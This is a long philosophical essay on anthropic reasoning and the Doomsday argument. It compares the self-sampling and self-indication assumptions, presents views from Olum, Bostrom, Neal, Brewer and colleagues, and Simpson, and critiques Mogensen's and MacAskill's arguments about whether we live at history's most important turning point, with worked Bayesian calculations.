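Olum has another argument that is harder for the other side to answer. Suppose God tosses the coin thousands of times and creates a group of people after each toss. About half of the groups will be large, so most people will be in large groups, and even SSA makes heads and tails about equally probable for someone in one of the first ten rooms. Yet if there is only one toss, SSA makes her 99 percent sure of heads. Leslie accepted this consequence, and said that in such cases we shouldn't estimate probabilities by asking which bets would win most often if the experiment were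 repeated. But it is strange for her confidence about her own toss to depend so heavily on whether there were other tosses.

### The presumptuous philosopher

Knowing our birth rank cancels the extra weight that SIA gives to large populations. Without that knowledge, nothing offsets that weight. Bostrom uses this fact in the main objection to SIA, in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*.

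Suppose that in 2100 physicists have narrowed the possible theories of the universe to two, which they consider equally plausible. One implies that a trillion trillion observers exist, and the other implies a trillion times as many. The physicists are preparing a simple experiment to find out which is right when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary. He says that because we exist, the second theory is already about a trillion times more likely. Knowing our birth rank could cancel this advantage, but none of us knows our rank among all the observers in the universe.

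Neal points out that the philosopher would keep believing his theory despite almost any experimental result. If a result contradicted him and had only a one in a million chance of being wrong, he would still favour his theory by a million to one. If one of the theories implied infinitely many observers, SIA would make it certain as long as its prior was above zero. Bostrom finds it absurd that we could settle an open question in physics by noticing that we exist.

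Olum is inclined to accept the philosopher's conclusion. If everyone agreed that there were many universes, some a trillion times as populous as others, we would all expect to be in a populous one. Olum sees no reason to think differently when only one of the possible universes is real. This will not persuade Bostrom, who thinks we should treat ourselves as if chosen at random only from the people who actually exist.

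Olum also suggests that a theory may deserve a lower prior the more observers it predicts. He imagines a stranger who asks you for a dollar and promises to give you ten tomorrow. If you would still refuse if he promised ten million, your confidence in him must fall at least as fast as the promised sum rises. A prior that fell in the same way as the number of observers rose would cancel the effect of SIA, and we would have to judge the two theories on their merits.

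This suggestion could undo Olum's own argument. If we also lowered the prior for a long human history in proportion to the number of people in it, SIA would only restore the original odds, and our birth rank would then shift them towards a short future. Olum therefore needs a reason to penalise large universes but not long futures. He might say that we have some evidence about the risks humanity faces, so we have less need for a general rule against large numbers.

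Neal makes a more useful distinction between two reasons theories can disagree about how many observers there are. They may differ about the size of the universe, or about how densely observers occur in a universe of the same size. He thinks the philosopher may well be right in the second case, and offers a test based on two people who have the same information and so ought to agree.

Suppose there are 100 humans and, with equal prior probability, either 100 Martians or only one. Each Martian has a different human partner. A human who has a Martian partner should favour the larger number of Martians by 100 to 1, because she was sure to have a partner if there were 100 Martians and had only a 1 percent chance if there was one. Her Martian partner was sure to have a human partner either way. If he regards himself as a random Martian and doesn't treat his own existence as evidence, he will think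 the two numbers equally likely, even if he and his partner share everything they know. If he uses SIA, he does treat his existence as evidence, and he favours the larger number by 100 to 1, as she does.

The test doesn't refute SSA, since the partners would also agree, on odds of about 50 to 1, if each reasoned as a random member of both species together. But it shows that a preference for more observers can follow from ordinary evidence. Neal draws no firm conclusion about theories that disagree about the size of the universe, which is the case Bostrom describes, so that part of the objection remains unanswered.

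### Adam, Eve and the wounded deer

SSA without SIA has strange results of its own. Bostrom describes several in *The Doomsday argument, Adam & Eve, UN⁺⁺, and Quantum Joe* (2001) and examines them again in *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*.

Adam and Eve are the first two humans, and they know that if Eve has a child, they will have billions of descendants. Ordinarily, they would put the chance of pregnancy at one half. A serpent argues that the chance is far lower. If Eve conceives, they will be the first two of at least two billion people, and under SSA the chance of being that early is at most one in a billion. If she doesn't, they are the only two people there will ever be, and their early position is no surprise. The serpent concludes that they can put the risk of pregnancy at about one in a billion.

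Another morning, Adam doesn't feel like hunting. He and Eve now have a reliable way of producing a child, and they resolve to use it unless a wounded deer limps past their cave, which normally has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. Under SSA, the odds are now about 100,000 to 1 in favor of a deer appearing. Eve uses the same method to choose the top card of a deck that Adam has already shuffled, so she seems to affect the past.

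The method would work for us too. Olum supposes that a nearby star has a 90 percent chance of exploding, which would do great damage on Earth but leave survivors. We could make a binding plan to colonise space if it explodes. If colonising space would multiply the total number of people by 1,000, SSA reduces the chance of an explosion to less than 1 percent. This is true even if the star has already exploded or failed to explode, and the light has not yet reached us.

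Bostrom denies that any of this gives Adam magical powers. Adam's resolution is only a sign that a deer will come, just as a falling barometer is a sign of rain but doesn't cause it. We also know, as Adam doesn't, that billions of people came after him. If the real Adam had tried his plan, almost certainly no deer would have appeared, even though it would have been reasonable for him to expect one.

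*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (*Synthese*) argues that Adam's expectation would be unreasonable. Good reasoning can mislead anyone who is unlucky, but a theory of probability should not make people confident of things they have no reason to expect. The paper adds a case with a known chance, in which a bomb will destroy the world if a random number generator picks 47 from the numbers 1 to 50. If this is the only serious danger, and the total number of people who ever live is 100 billion with the explosion and 100 trillion without it, SSA raises the probability of a 47 from 2 percent to about 95 percent.

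The paper discusses a way out suggested by Milan Ćirković. Perhaps Adam should expect something else to prevent him from having many descendants, such as never carrying out his plan. But it is hardly less strange to treat the remote consequences of an act as a reason to think you won't perform it.

Bostrom explains away the apparent magic in these results, but he finds what remains "sufficiently repugnant" to look for a more general theory than SSA. He rejects SIA because of the presumptuous philosopher, and SSA in its simplest form because of Adam and Eve.

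Both sets of results are uncomfortable, but Adam's confidence seems harder to defend. We know from experience roughly how often wounded deer pass by, and we know the chance that a random number generator will produce 47. Nobody has a comparable basis for assigning equal probabilities to two theories about the size of the universe, so it is less clear how wrong the philosopher is.

### Conditioning on everything you know

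Neal hopes to do without both assumptions. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, he proposes that you take into account everything you remember, even the name of your kindergarten teacher, in case it matters. You would treat all this only as evidence that *someone* with those memories exists, leaving out the "indexical" information that this person is you.

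Your memories include roughly when you were born. If N is smaller than your birth rank, r, nobody has those memories. If N is at least r, exactly one person has that rank, and there is some tiny probability, ε, that all her other memories match yours. Therefore:

P(someone has your memories | N) = ε if N is at least r, and 0 if N is less than r

The factor of 1/N no longer appears. The number of people who live after you doesn't affect ε, since none of them could have your birth rank. The posterior is again the prior with the impossible totals removed.

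Neal's method gives the same results as SSA and SIA together unless the universe is so large that someone elsewhere probably has exactly your memories. That would take an extraordinary amount of space, because he roughly estimates that the number of possible sets of human memories has about 30 billion digits.

Simpson thinks it is a mistake to infer that there are many observers because your own memories were so improbable. He compares this to learning that a certain set of six numbers once came up in the British National Lottery. You can't infer that there have been many draws, because someone chose those numbers to tell you about after they had come up. This objection may work against inferences about life elsewhere, but it doesn't apply to Neal's treatment of the Doomsday argument. In that treatment, the probability of your memories, ε, is the same for every possible total N, so their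 improbability doesn't favour a larger total.

Brewer and colleagues accept Neal's calculation but add a step. They ask how probable it is both that someone with all of Alice's memories exists and that, out of everyone who exists, Alice is the one whose evidence we are considering. If N people exist, the second part has a probability of 1/N. The likelihood then becomes ε × 1/N, which restores the Doomsday argument.

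They call this *full indexical conditioning*. Neal had considered such a method but set it aside because it seemed to require each person to have some mysterious "essence" in addition to her memories. Brewer and colleagues give a more ordinary example, in which a professor writes a computer program that will draw conclusions from its user's memories. If there are N observers, the professor can't predict which of them will use it.

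They make the change because Neal's method can lead to presumptuous conclusions. In their example, Alice has spent her whole life in a prison cell, and her prior for the chance of life arising on a suitable planet is spread evenly over many orders of magnitude. Under Neal's method, she should be 99.9 percent sure that the chance is above one in a thousand, just because she exists. With the extra step, she learns only that the chance of observers arising is probably not so low that there would have been none.

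The two sides disagree about whether, once you have taken into account that someone with your memories exists, the fact that you are that person is further evidence. Neither side has an independent way to settle this. Neal points to the absurdity of the Doomsday argument, and Brewer and colleagues point to the absurdity of learning astronomy in a prison cell.

Brewer and colleagues also call the effect of the factor they restore "relatively modest" beside a strong prior. But they say this of their example, the last survivor of a calamity, whose prior would be much stronger than ours. For us, the same factor outweighs even an optimistic prior based on the evidence about catastrophe.

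Neal says that his conclusions imply "some pessimism" about our future, though less than the Doomsday argument does. His method favours theories on which intelligent species are common, yet we see no sign of any others. One possible explanation is that few species ever spread beyond their own planets. His pessimism therefore comes from astronomical evidence rather than from our birth rank.

### Simpson's attempt to avoid the cancellation

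Knowing about other civilisations would matter even to someone who rejects SIA. Bostrom imagines that we know of a million civilisations with 200 billion members each and a million with 200 trillion each. Most people are in the large ones, so before considering our birth rank, we should expect our civilisation to be large. Our low rank cancels that expectation, and we are left with the ordinary estimate of humanity's prospects. But if we don't know how large civilisations usually become, our low rank is evidence that most of them stay small, and that ours probably will too.

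Simpson bases his version of the Doomsday argument on this uncertainty. He claims that its result, about a 0.2 percent annual risk of global catastrophe, is the same whether or not we accept SIA.

In his model, each civilisation is an urn whose balls are numbered from 1 upwards. You pool the balls from all the urns and draw one. Suppose there are 10^20 balls in total. They could have come from 500 million urns with 200 billion balls each, or from 500,000 urns with 200 trillion each. Every urn contains one ball with the number 60 billion, so you are 1,000 times more likely to draw that number in the first case. SIA makes no difference, because the number of balls is the same in both cases.

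The argument avoids SIA's effect only because Simpson holds the number of observers fixed. He later lets it vary, but still assumes that it does not depend on how large civilisations usually become. A universe in which civilisations die early must therefore contain correspondingly more of them. It is hard to see why it would, since how often intelligent life arises depends on planets and biology, not on the later events that determine how long it lasts.

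Suppose instead that there are 500,000 civilisations whether they are all large or all small. If they are large, there are 1,000 times as many observers, so SIA favours large civilisations by a factor of 1,000. A birth rank of 60 billion favours small civilisations by the same factor, so the two cancel as before. Simpson has therefore replaced one disputed assumption with another.

The figure of 0.2 percent also depends on Simpson's prior for the sizes of civilisations. He assumes that sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which there is a minimum size, N_m, and larger civilisations are progressively rarer. He gives N_m a prior proportional to 1/N_m. The posterior for our own total, N, is then proportional to 1/N^2, however quickly large civilisations become rarer. Gott's rule gives the same posterior. Without the factor that favours small civilisations, the model would give 1/N, so Simpson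 has in effect started from the prior that Gott adopted when he replied to critics of his rule. Simpson criticises the usual cancellation for relying on a prior whose probabilities do not add up to one, but his own prior for N_m has the same defect.

With 100 billion births so far and 140 million a year from now on, the chance that humanity ends within the next year is 140 million divided by about 100 billion, or 0.14 percent. Simpson allows the number of past births to be up to three times higher or lower, which raises this to about 0.17 percent. He reports a 13 percent chance of extinction before the end of the century, which is also about 0.17 percent a year. None of these estimates is based on information about nuclear weapons, disease or any other danger.

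### Who counts as one of us?

Anyone who uses SSA must also decide who belongs in the reference class. Olum shows how awkward this can be with a variant of his coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten humans in the first ten rooms. If it lands tails, God creates ten humans in those rooms and 990 chimpanzees in the others. You are one of the humans. Under SSA, you should be 99 percent sure of heads if chimpanzees belong in your reference class, and undecided if they do not. Your confidence in heads therefore depends on whether chimpanzees reason well enough to be included, even though you already know you aren't one.

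With SIA added, the answer is one half in both cases. Neal proves more generally that the choice of reference class doesn't affect the result, as long as the class includes everyone who might have had your evidence. Suppose a hypothesis implies that your reference class has C members, of whom D have exactly your evidence. SSA gives your evidence a likelihood of D/C, and SIA multiplies the prior by C, so C cancels out.

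Bostrom compares choosing a reference class to choosing a prior, which most people who use Bayes' theorem accept is partly a matter of judgement. Neal rejects the comparison because a prior expresses beliefs about the world and a reference class does not. If our descendants will colonise the galaxy only after implanting computers in their brains, he says, the Doomsday argument may not apply to whether they will colonise it. Whether it applies depends on whether we decide to call them human, and that decision is not evidence about what will happen.

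Simpson thinks the problem is much less serious, and so do Brewer and colleagues. Simpson compares a person's place in time to their latitude. The number of people born south of you is a reasonable guide to the number born north of you, whether you count everyone in your country or everyone in the world. Each class gives an estimate of its own size, and these estimates need not conflict. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of class doesn't affect the conclusions that matter if the class is large enough for the question.

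When the question is how many humans will ever live, the strength of the Doomsday argument can depend on whether the reference class includes nonhumans as well as all humans. Suppose we knew that 10^17 aliens existed and included them in the class. If N is the total number of humans, the likelihood of being a human with our birth rank would be 1/(10^17 + N). The Bayes factor favoring 100 billion humans over 100 trillion would then be only about 1.001, compared with 1,000 if we counted humans alone.

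Someone could avoid the argument by leaving all future people out of her reference class. Bostrom's replacement for SSA lets the reference class vary, partly to avoid results like Adam's. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* calls it "strangely parochial" to exclude people just because they live later. The exclusion is especially hard to justify for someone who has forgotten what year it is, since the people she leaves out might include her.

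Excluding successors who are very different from us is more reasonable, but it changes what the argument predicts. The table shows the posteriors for three futures under SSA without SIA, starting from invented priors. In the first, humanity goes extinct after 100 billion people have lived. In the second, humans give way at that point to 100 trillion successors of a very different kind. In the third, people like us continue until 100 trillion have lived.

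| Future | Prior | Posterior if successors count | Posterior if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 5% | about 98% | about 10% |
| Replacement by successors | 45% | about 1% | about 90% |
| Many more people like us | 50% | about 1% | about 0.1% |

If our reference class includes our successors, extinction is almost certain. If it excludes them, a future with a vast number of inhabitants remains about 90 percent likely, and we can conclude only that few of them will be like us. Our birth rank is then equally probable under extinction and replacement, so it leaves the odds between them at 1 to 9. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), all three probabilities return to their priors whichever reference class we choose.

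## Does living at a dangerous turning point strengthen the case for a short future?

If the self-indication assumption (SIA) is right, our existence cancels the evidence from our birth rank, leaving only the evidence about catastrophe. Mogensen argues that our apparent importance in history still counts against a vast future. We seem to live at a time when people can affect whether humanity survives, which would make us some of the most important people ever to live. This would be less of a coincidence if humanity were about to die out, because we would be among the most important of a much smaller number of people.

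### What makes a person important

Mogensen measures a person's importance by what she could do, not by what she achieves. Take one action open to her. Each of its possible consequences would make human history as a whole better or worse than if she had made no difference to events. We measure the size of each difference, ignoring whether it is for better or worse, multiply it by the probability of that consequence on her evidence, and add up the results. Her importance is the highest total that any of her possible actions would give:

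importance = maximum over actions of the sum of (probability of each consequence × size of the difference it makes)

Mogensen cites a deliberately low estimate by Bostrom that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. On that estimate, someone who could reduce the risk by that much, perhaps by campaigning for nuclear disarmament, would be 100,000 times as important as someone in a safer age who could save at most 1,000 lives.

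People can be important without succeeding or even trying. A generation that could have prevented extinction but did nothing was still important. Someone who could cause a catastrophe is as important as someone who could, with the same probability, prevent an equally bad one.

Mogensen does not count people in the recent past as being as important as we are, even though they may have influenced which weapons we have and who controls them, because they could not have predicted those effects. His definition of importance doesn't quite support this, because he ignores whether each difference is good or bad before adding them up. If an action is equally likely to do great good or great harm, the two add together instead of cancelling out, so a person whose actions had huge but unpredictable effects could count as very important. The definition would fit his view of the past better if he added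 the differences first and then ignored whether the total was good or bad.

### From importance to extinction

Mogensen again compares a short future, in which 100 billion people ever live, with a vast future, in which 100 trillion do. He assumes that in either future, 10 billion people live during the time of perils, and only they are at least as important as we are.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), your chance of being one of these important people equals their share of everyone who ever lives. They make up 10 percent of people in the short future and 0.01 percent in the vast one, so the Bayes factor is 1,000 in favour of the short future. As with our birth rank, this raises a 5 percent prior for the short future to a posterior of about 98 percent.

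The exact figures matter little. Harris notes in *Summary*, a short account of the paper for the Global Priorities Institute, that the result would be the same if only one billion or 100 million people were so important, because both percentages would shrink by the same factor. If the short future contained 200 billion people instead of 100 billion, which would also fit the higher count of past births, the Bayes factor would fall to 500, but the posterior would fall only to about 96 percent.

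The argument requires that few people in the vast future are as important as we are. Mogensen considers that danger could return much later. For example, the stars will stop shining after about 10^14 years, and carbon-based life will become physically impossible after about 10^40 years. He replies that the people who face those dangers will have far fewer future lives to protect, so they will be less important than we are. A vast future could also contain many decisive periods like ours, but humanity would be unlikely to survive them all, just as it would be unlikely to survive a constant high risk.

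### Why Mogensen thinks birth rank adds nothing

Mogensen says that very few people find the original Doomsday argument convincing, so he looks for a flaw in it that his own argument does not share. He finds one in a debate about whether the Doomsday argument needs birth ranks at all. He doesn't think the flaw is the difficulty of choosing a reference class, since anyone who reasons from frequencies has to choose one.

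*The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank* (Monton, 2002) shows that you can make the argument without knowing your birth rank, as long as you know you have some property that the same number of people will have in either future. Monton's example was being alone at 323 Main Street in Lexington, Kentucky, during a particular minute of 9 April 2002. Exactly one person had that property, whether 200 billion or 200 trillion people will ever live. Under SSA, Monton was 1,000 times more likely to find himself there if the total was 200 billion, which raised his probability for that total from 5 to 98 percent.

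Monton tries to defend SIA against the case of the presumptuous philosopher, who is a trillion times more confident in the more populous universe because he exists. The philosopher doesn't know his birth rank among all observers, but he knows where he is. If both theories agree on how many observers there are in his region, his location favours the less populous universe by a factor of a trillion, which cancels the effect of SIA. Monton agrees with Bostrom that the philosopher's confidence would be absurd, but he denies that SIA leads to it.

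Mogensen thinks the philosopher needs to know only "I am here now", as long as "here now" refers to a point that exactly one observer occupies on either theory. But this reply could bring the Doomsday argument back. Suppose SIA favours the vast future by a factor of 1,000, and your location cancels that. If your birth rank then favours the short future by another factor of 1,000, the overall result favours the short future by 1,000.

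He answers that your location already contains the relevant information about your birth rank. If one fact implies another, learning the second after the first tells you nothing new. Statisticians say that the first fact *screens off* the second. For example, if you know a witness reported that a mugger wore a blue jumper, you learn nothing more from hearing that the witness reported either a blue jumper or a green elephant.

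If somebody would be here now even in the short future, humanity has not yet reached the point at which the short future ends. You must therefore have been born before everyone who exists only in the vast future. This is true of everyone in the short future but only 0.1 percent of people in the vast future, so it favors the short future by a Bayes factor of 1,000. Learning that you are exactly the 60 billionth person gives the same factor, so it adds no evidence beyond your location.

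Bradley (2005), in *No Doomsday Argument without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, had used the same connection to defend Bostrom. Bradley argues that Monton's argument works only because people who know their location implicitly know something about their birth rank. Mogensen agrees about the connection but calls this defense a "Pyrrhic victory" for the Doomsday argument, because if knowing your location already gives you that information, your birth rank cannot be further evidence.

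Mogensen is right that we should not count location and birth rank as two separate pieces of evidence. But this refutes the Doomsday argument only if we also accept SIA. Without SIA, your location alone raises the probability of the short future from 5 to 98 percent, so a defender of the argument could reach the same conclusion without mentioning birth ranks.

### One cancellation, two shifts

Importance seems to be different, because knowing "I am here now" does not tell you that nuclear weapons exist or that you can do anything to prevent their use. One might object that we infer our importance from living when we do. Mogensen replies that "here now" and "on Earth during the time of perils" can refer to the same place and time without giving you the same information, since you could know that you are here now and have no idea that humanity is in danger.

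He concludes that your importance is still evidence once you know your location, so you should update on both. SIA could cancel the shift from either location or importance, but using it to cancel both would be double counting. In odds form, the whole argument is as follows.

| What you take into account | Odds of the short future to the vast one, according to Mogensen |
|---|---|
| Evidence about catastrophe | 1 to 19 |
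| You exist (SIA) | 1 to 19,000 |
| You are here now | 1 to 19 |
| You are the 60 billionth person | 1 to 19 |
| You are important | 1,000 to 19 |

If this were correct, even someone who accepts SIA would have to be about 98 percent confident in the short future. Mogensen is right that SIA can be used only once, but his conclusion also requires the last row to contribute a new factor of 1,000.

### Testing the last step

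Neither Mogensen nor Harris makes the following calculation, but it uses only the numbers in Mogensen's own model.

Mogensen gets his factor of 1,000 by asking how likely a person chosen at random from everyone who ever lives is to be important. But by the time you consider your importance, you already know that you are one of the first 100 billion people, who exist in both futures. The relevant likelihoods are therefore the chances, in each future, that a person chosen at random from those 100 billion is important.

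In both the short and the vast future, the same 10 billion people are important, and they make up 10 percent of the first 100 billion. The Bayes factor is 10 percent divided by 10 percent, which is 1, so learning that you are important leaves the odds at 1 to 19.

To see where the factor of 1,000 went, we can split up the 0.01 percent chance of being important in the vast future:

0.01% = 0.1% × 10%

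In the long future, 0.1 percent is the chance of being among the first 100 billion people, and 10 percent is the chance that one of those people is important. In the short future, these chances are 100 percent and 10 percent. The two futures differ only in how likely you are to be among the first 100 billion, and you already took that into account when you updated on your location. Mogensen's calculation therefore counts our early position twice, though he accuses anyone who uses SIA twice of double counting.

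Brewer and colleagues illustrate the rule with an everyday example. The share of the world's people who were born in Sydney equals the share born in Australia multiplied by the share of those born in Australia who were born in Sydney. Suppose you learn that a woman was born in Australia, and then that she was born in Sydney. You should judge how surprising the second fact is by comparing her with other people born in Australia. Comparing her with everyone in the world would count her Australian birth twice.

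Mogensen misses this because he asks only whether your location *implies* that you are important. If it did, your importance would add no evidence, but a fact can also add no evidence when nothing you already know implies it. You can't infer from "I am here now" that you are left-handed, yet discovering that you are left-handed gives you no evidence about which future is true, because the share of left-handed people among the first 100 billion is the same in both. In Mogensen's model, the same is true of discovering that you are important.

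We can check this by considering all the evidence at once, as Brewer and colleagues recommend. For Alice, the observer in their examples, the likelihood is again ε/N if N is at least her birth rank, where ε is the chance that the person with that rank matches her in every other way, including her importance. In Mogensen's model, the person with that rank is equally likely to be important in either future, so ε is the same in both. The two likelihoods therefore differ only in the factor 1/N, which favours the short future by a single factor of 1,000 rather than two.

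Brewer and colleagues do not think SIA cancels that factor. They note that a factor of N would appear only if we left Alice's birth rank out of her description, and would disappear once we included it. With Mogensen's prior of 5 percent, they would therefore give the short future a probability of about 98 percent, while someone who accepts SIA would stay at 5 percent. Both answers are the same whether or not we take importance into account.

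### Does it matter what you learn first?

Mogensen says his argument depends on your noticing where you are before you discover that you are important. If you discovered your importance first, he says, SIA would cancel the shift from that discovery instead, and nothing would cancel the shift towards a short future from learning your location. He finds it hard to imagine a realistic case in which this would happen.

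Under ordinary Bayesian updating, the order of the evidence cannot affect your final beliefs. Jacobs (2025), in *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision*, proves this and gives the example of updating an estimate of bird populations after two counts made a year apart, where using the second count first gives the same result. Some rules for updating on *uncertain* evidence do depend on the order, but Mogensen treats a person's location and importance as known facts.

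Mogensen's final odds do not violate this principle, because he multiplies by 1,000 for location and by 1,000 for importance in either order. But each factor is right only for whichever fact you learn first, and the factor for the second fact has to take the first into account.

Suppose you learn that you are important before you know where you are. You have a 10 percent chance of being important in the short future and a 0.01 percent chance in the vast one, which gives a Bayes factor of 1,000 in favor of the short future. When you then learn your location, the Bayes factor for that second update is 1, because exactly one of the 10 billion important people is at that location in either future, making the likelihood 1 in 10 billion in both.

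| Order of learning | Factor from the first fact | Factor from the second fact | Combined factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, then importance | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Importance, then location | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

Living early in history and living at a dangerous turning point together favor a short future by a single factor of 1,000. The self-indication assumption (SIA) is enough to cancel that factor, whichever of the two facts you learn first.

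The order also affects Mogensen's objection to the original Doomsday argument. He distinguishes a strong version, which says that we should be more confident in a short future once we have considered everything, from a weak version, which says only that our birth rank is *some* evidence for one. He rejects both, but admits in a footnote that his objection to the weak version fails if you learn your birth rank before your location, because the birth rank would then provide the factor of 1,000 and the location would add nothing.

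The weak version therefore depends partly on which fact we credit with changing our expectations. Most of us could not say which we learned first, roughly when we were born or where we were, and the order should not affect how long we expect humanity to last. Brewer and colleagues avoid the question by not treating such facts as separate discoveries. In one of their examples, Alice has known she is Welsh for as long as she can remember, and they see no need to imagine that she forgot this and later learned it again.

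### When else could the turning point have come?

Mogensen could reply that his model was only a simplification. It places the time of perils at the same point in history in both futures, but perhaps we should not assume this in advance. In a vast future, the time of perils could come much later, for instance after 50 trillion people have lived. In the short future, humanity dies out during the time of perils, so that period must fall within the first 100 billion births. Discovering that we are living in the time of perils now could then be evidence for the short future.

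How strong the evidence is depends on a probability that Mogensen does not give. Suppose that, if the future is vast, there is a probability q that the time of perils falls within the first 100 billion births. Someone who already knows she is one of those people has a 10 percent chance of being important if the future is short, but only 10 percent × q if it is vast. Therefore:

Bayes factor in favour of the short future = 1/q

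The table shows how the result depends on q, starting from odds of 1 to 19 and assuming that SIA and our location have already cancelled each other out.

| When the time of perils could come in a vast future | q | Bayes factor | Posterior for the short future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly within the first 100 billion births | 100% | 1 | 5% |
| Equally likely in each tenfold step from 1 billion to 100 trillion births | 40% | 2.5 | about 12% |
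| Probably later, with a one in ten chance of coming early | 10% | 10 | about 34% |
| Equally likely at any point in the 100 trillion births | 0.1% | 1,000 | about 98% |

Mogensen's figure of 98 percent reappears only in the last row, which assumes that the turning point is equally likely to come at any point in a vast history. SSA does not justify that assumption, because reasoning as if you were a random person implies nothing about when people will invent nuclear weapons. Someone who relies on ignorance instead has to choose a scale, as with the prior over N. Spreading the turning point evenly over orders of magnitude, as in the second row, gives a posterior of 12 percent, while spreading it evenly over individual births, as in the last row, gives 98 percent.

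Sagan expected such a dangerous period to begin soon after a species discovers science. At the 2022 birth rate, it would take about 740,000 years to reach a total of 100 trillion people. If the turning point were equally likely to come at any time in that period, humanity would probably wait hundreds of thousands of years for it. It is hard to see why the means of self-destruction would take that long to appear, given that physicists built nuclear weapons within a few centuries of the start of modern science. That is a reason to think q is much higher than 0.1 percent, although later technologies could be more decisive than any we have now.

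A low value of q also makes it less likely that we are important. Someone who knows that she is one of the first 100 billion people, but has not yet considered any evidence about present dangers, should give herself a 10 percent chance of being important if the turning point had to come early, and about a 0.5 percent chance if it was equally likely to come at any point in a vast future. Mogensen's calculation takes our importance as given, but the low q that would restore his 98 percent also makes that premise less likely.

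## How improbable is it, before any evidence, that we live at the turning point?

Mogensen's importance argument draws conclusions about the future from our importance. MacAskill instead starts from a vast future and asks how likely we are to be among the most important people in it. He concludes that the prior is tiny, whatever we later decide about the dangers of this century.

### What MacAskill means by influence

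MacAskill asks whether people who care about the long-term future should spend their money now or invest it for later. At a real return of 5 percent a year, an investment would grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years. The case for waiting is therefore strong unless today's opportunities to do good are much better than later ones.

He defines a person's influence as the expected good she could do by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it. Investing here includes recruiting other altruists as well as saving money.

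Like importance in Mogensen's sense, influence depends on what people could do with the knowledge they have, not on what they actually do. A hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole future of the species, but had no way of knowing it, was not influential in this sense. Two people alive at the same time can also differ greatly in influence. MacAskill gives the example of a farmer in the Central African Republic, who could not use today's opportunities to protect the long-term future even if those opportunities were the best in history.

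### One in a million trillion

MacAskill tests the claim that we are among the very most influential people ever, out of an astronomical number who will ever live. To make the claim precise, he suggests reading "the very most influential" as the top million.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), if n people will live, your prior chance of being among the million most influential is a million divided by n. For a hundred trillion people, that is one in 100 million. For the trillion trillion who might live around 0.1 percent of the Milky Way's stars, it is one in a million trillion, which MacAskill compares to dealing three royal flushes in a row from a well-shuffled pack.

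The choice of a million makes little difference. We could ask instead whether the whole present generation, about 8 billion people, is the most influential group of that size. With a trillion trillion people, the prior is still only about 1 in 125 trillion.

MacAskill distinguishes this argument from the Doomsday argument. He accepts the self-indication assumption (SIA), which cancels the Doomsday argument, but even someone who is certain that the future will be vast has to ask where she stands in it. His prior takes the population size as given, so SIA doesn't change it.

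Comparing ourselves with everyone who will ever live is less relevant to MacAskill's practical question. If we can pass money on for only about a thousand years, we need to compare ourselves only with people who will live in that time. MacAskill discusses this narrower claim and agrees that it is much more plausible before any evidence. At the present birth rate, about 135 billion people will be born in the next thousand years. Adding the 8 billion already alive gives a prior of about 1 in 140,000 for being among the top million. This is still low, but it is trillions of times higher than one in a million trillion, and it does not depend on whether anyone settles the galaxy.

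### Parfit did not assume that we survive

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill's hypothesis differs from Parfit's. Parfit claimed that we live in humanity's most dangerous period and will survive it if we act wisely, which would make preventing extinction especially urgent. MacAskill's version assumes that an astronomical number of people will live. Someone who knew it was true would see no urgency in preventing extinction this century, since she would already know that humanity survives.

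Mogensen suggests an easy repair. We can assume that the expected size of the future population is astronomical, rather than its actual size. Someone who thinks humanity may well die out soon can accept this, because a modest chance of a trillion trillion people is enough to make the expected size enormous.

But the repair changes the prior. Let M be the number of people now alive or still to be born, in millions. If we knew M, SSA would give you a chance of 1/M of being among the million most influential of them. We don't know M, so we have to weight the chance for each possible value by the probability of that value:

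P(you are in the top million) = sum over m of P(M = m) × 1/m = E(1/M)

E stands for the expected value, or probability-weighted average. E(1/M) can be very different from 1/E(M), which is one divided by the average population. Suppose a coin toss decides whether M is 1 or 1,000. The average of M is 500.5, and one divided by that is about 0.2 percent. But if M is 1 you are certain to be in the top million, so your overall chance, E(1/M), is just over 50 percent. This chance comes mostly from the small population, which adds little to E(M).

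Mogensen applies this to a 10 percent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. If we give the other 90 percent to a population of a trillion trillion, the result is:

E(1/M) = 0.1 × 1/7,700 + 0.9 × 1/10^18 ≈ 1/77,000

This probability is about 13 trillion times higher than one in a million trillion. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, and including any other short futures would raise it further.

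### What the correction leaves standing

Mogensen credits a similar point to William Kiely, who commented on an earlier version of MacAskill's argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill 2019). That version, posted on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, compared centuries rather than people. MacAskill supposed that civilisation had a 0.01 percent chance of lasting a trillion years, which gives an expected future of at least a million centuries. He therefore took one in a million as a natural prior for the present century being the most influential.

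Kiely replied that if humanity dies out this century, this century is the most influential of those remaining, so the prior cannot be lower than the chance of extinction this century. He also noticed that the probabilities added up to more than 1. Civilisation might last ten billion centuries, and giving each a one-in-a-million chance makes a total of 10,000.

His own method divides the chance of each possible lifespan by the number of centuries in it. The table shows his two examples.

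| Risk of extinction | Expected number of centuries | One divided by that number | Kiely's prior for the present century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% in every century | about 100 | 1% | 4.65% |
| 10% in this century, then none until the 1,000th | about 900 | 0.11% | 10.09% |

MacAskill accepted that he had averaged in the wrong way. In March 2020 he added a note to the post clarifying that he had meant a prior conditional on how long civilisation lasts. If it lasts n centuries, the chance that ours is the most influential is 1/n. He also said that the claim to focus on was that we live at the most influential time *and* have an enormous future ahead of us. The definition that Mogensen criticises, which MacAskill published later that year, includes both parts.

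In Mogensen's example, your chance of being in the top million rises to 1 in 77,000 almost entirely because you might belong to the last generation. The chance that you are in the top million and that a trillion trillion people follow is still about one in a million trillion. MacAskill told Kiely that this second chance is the one that matters, because being the most influential person is much less important in a small population than in a vast one.

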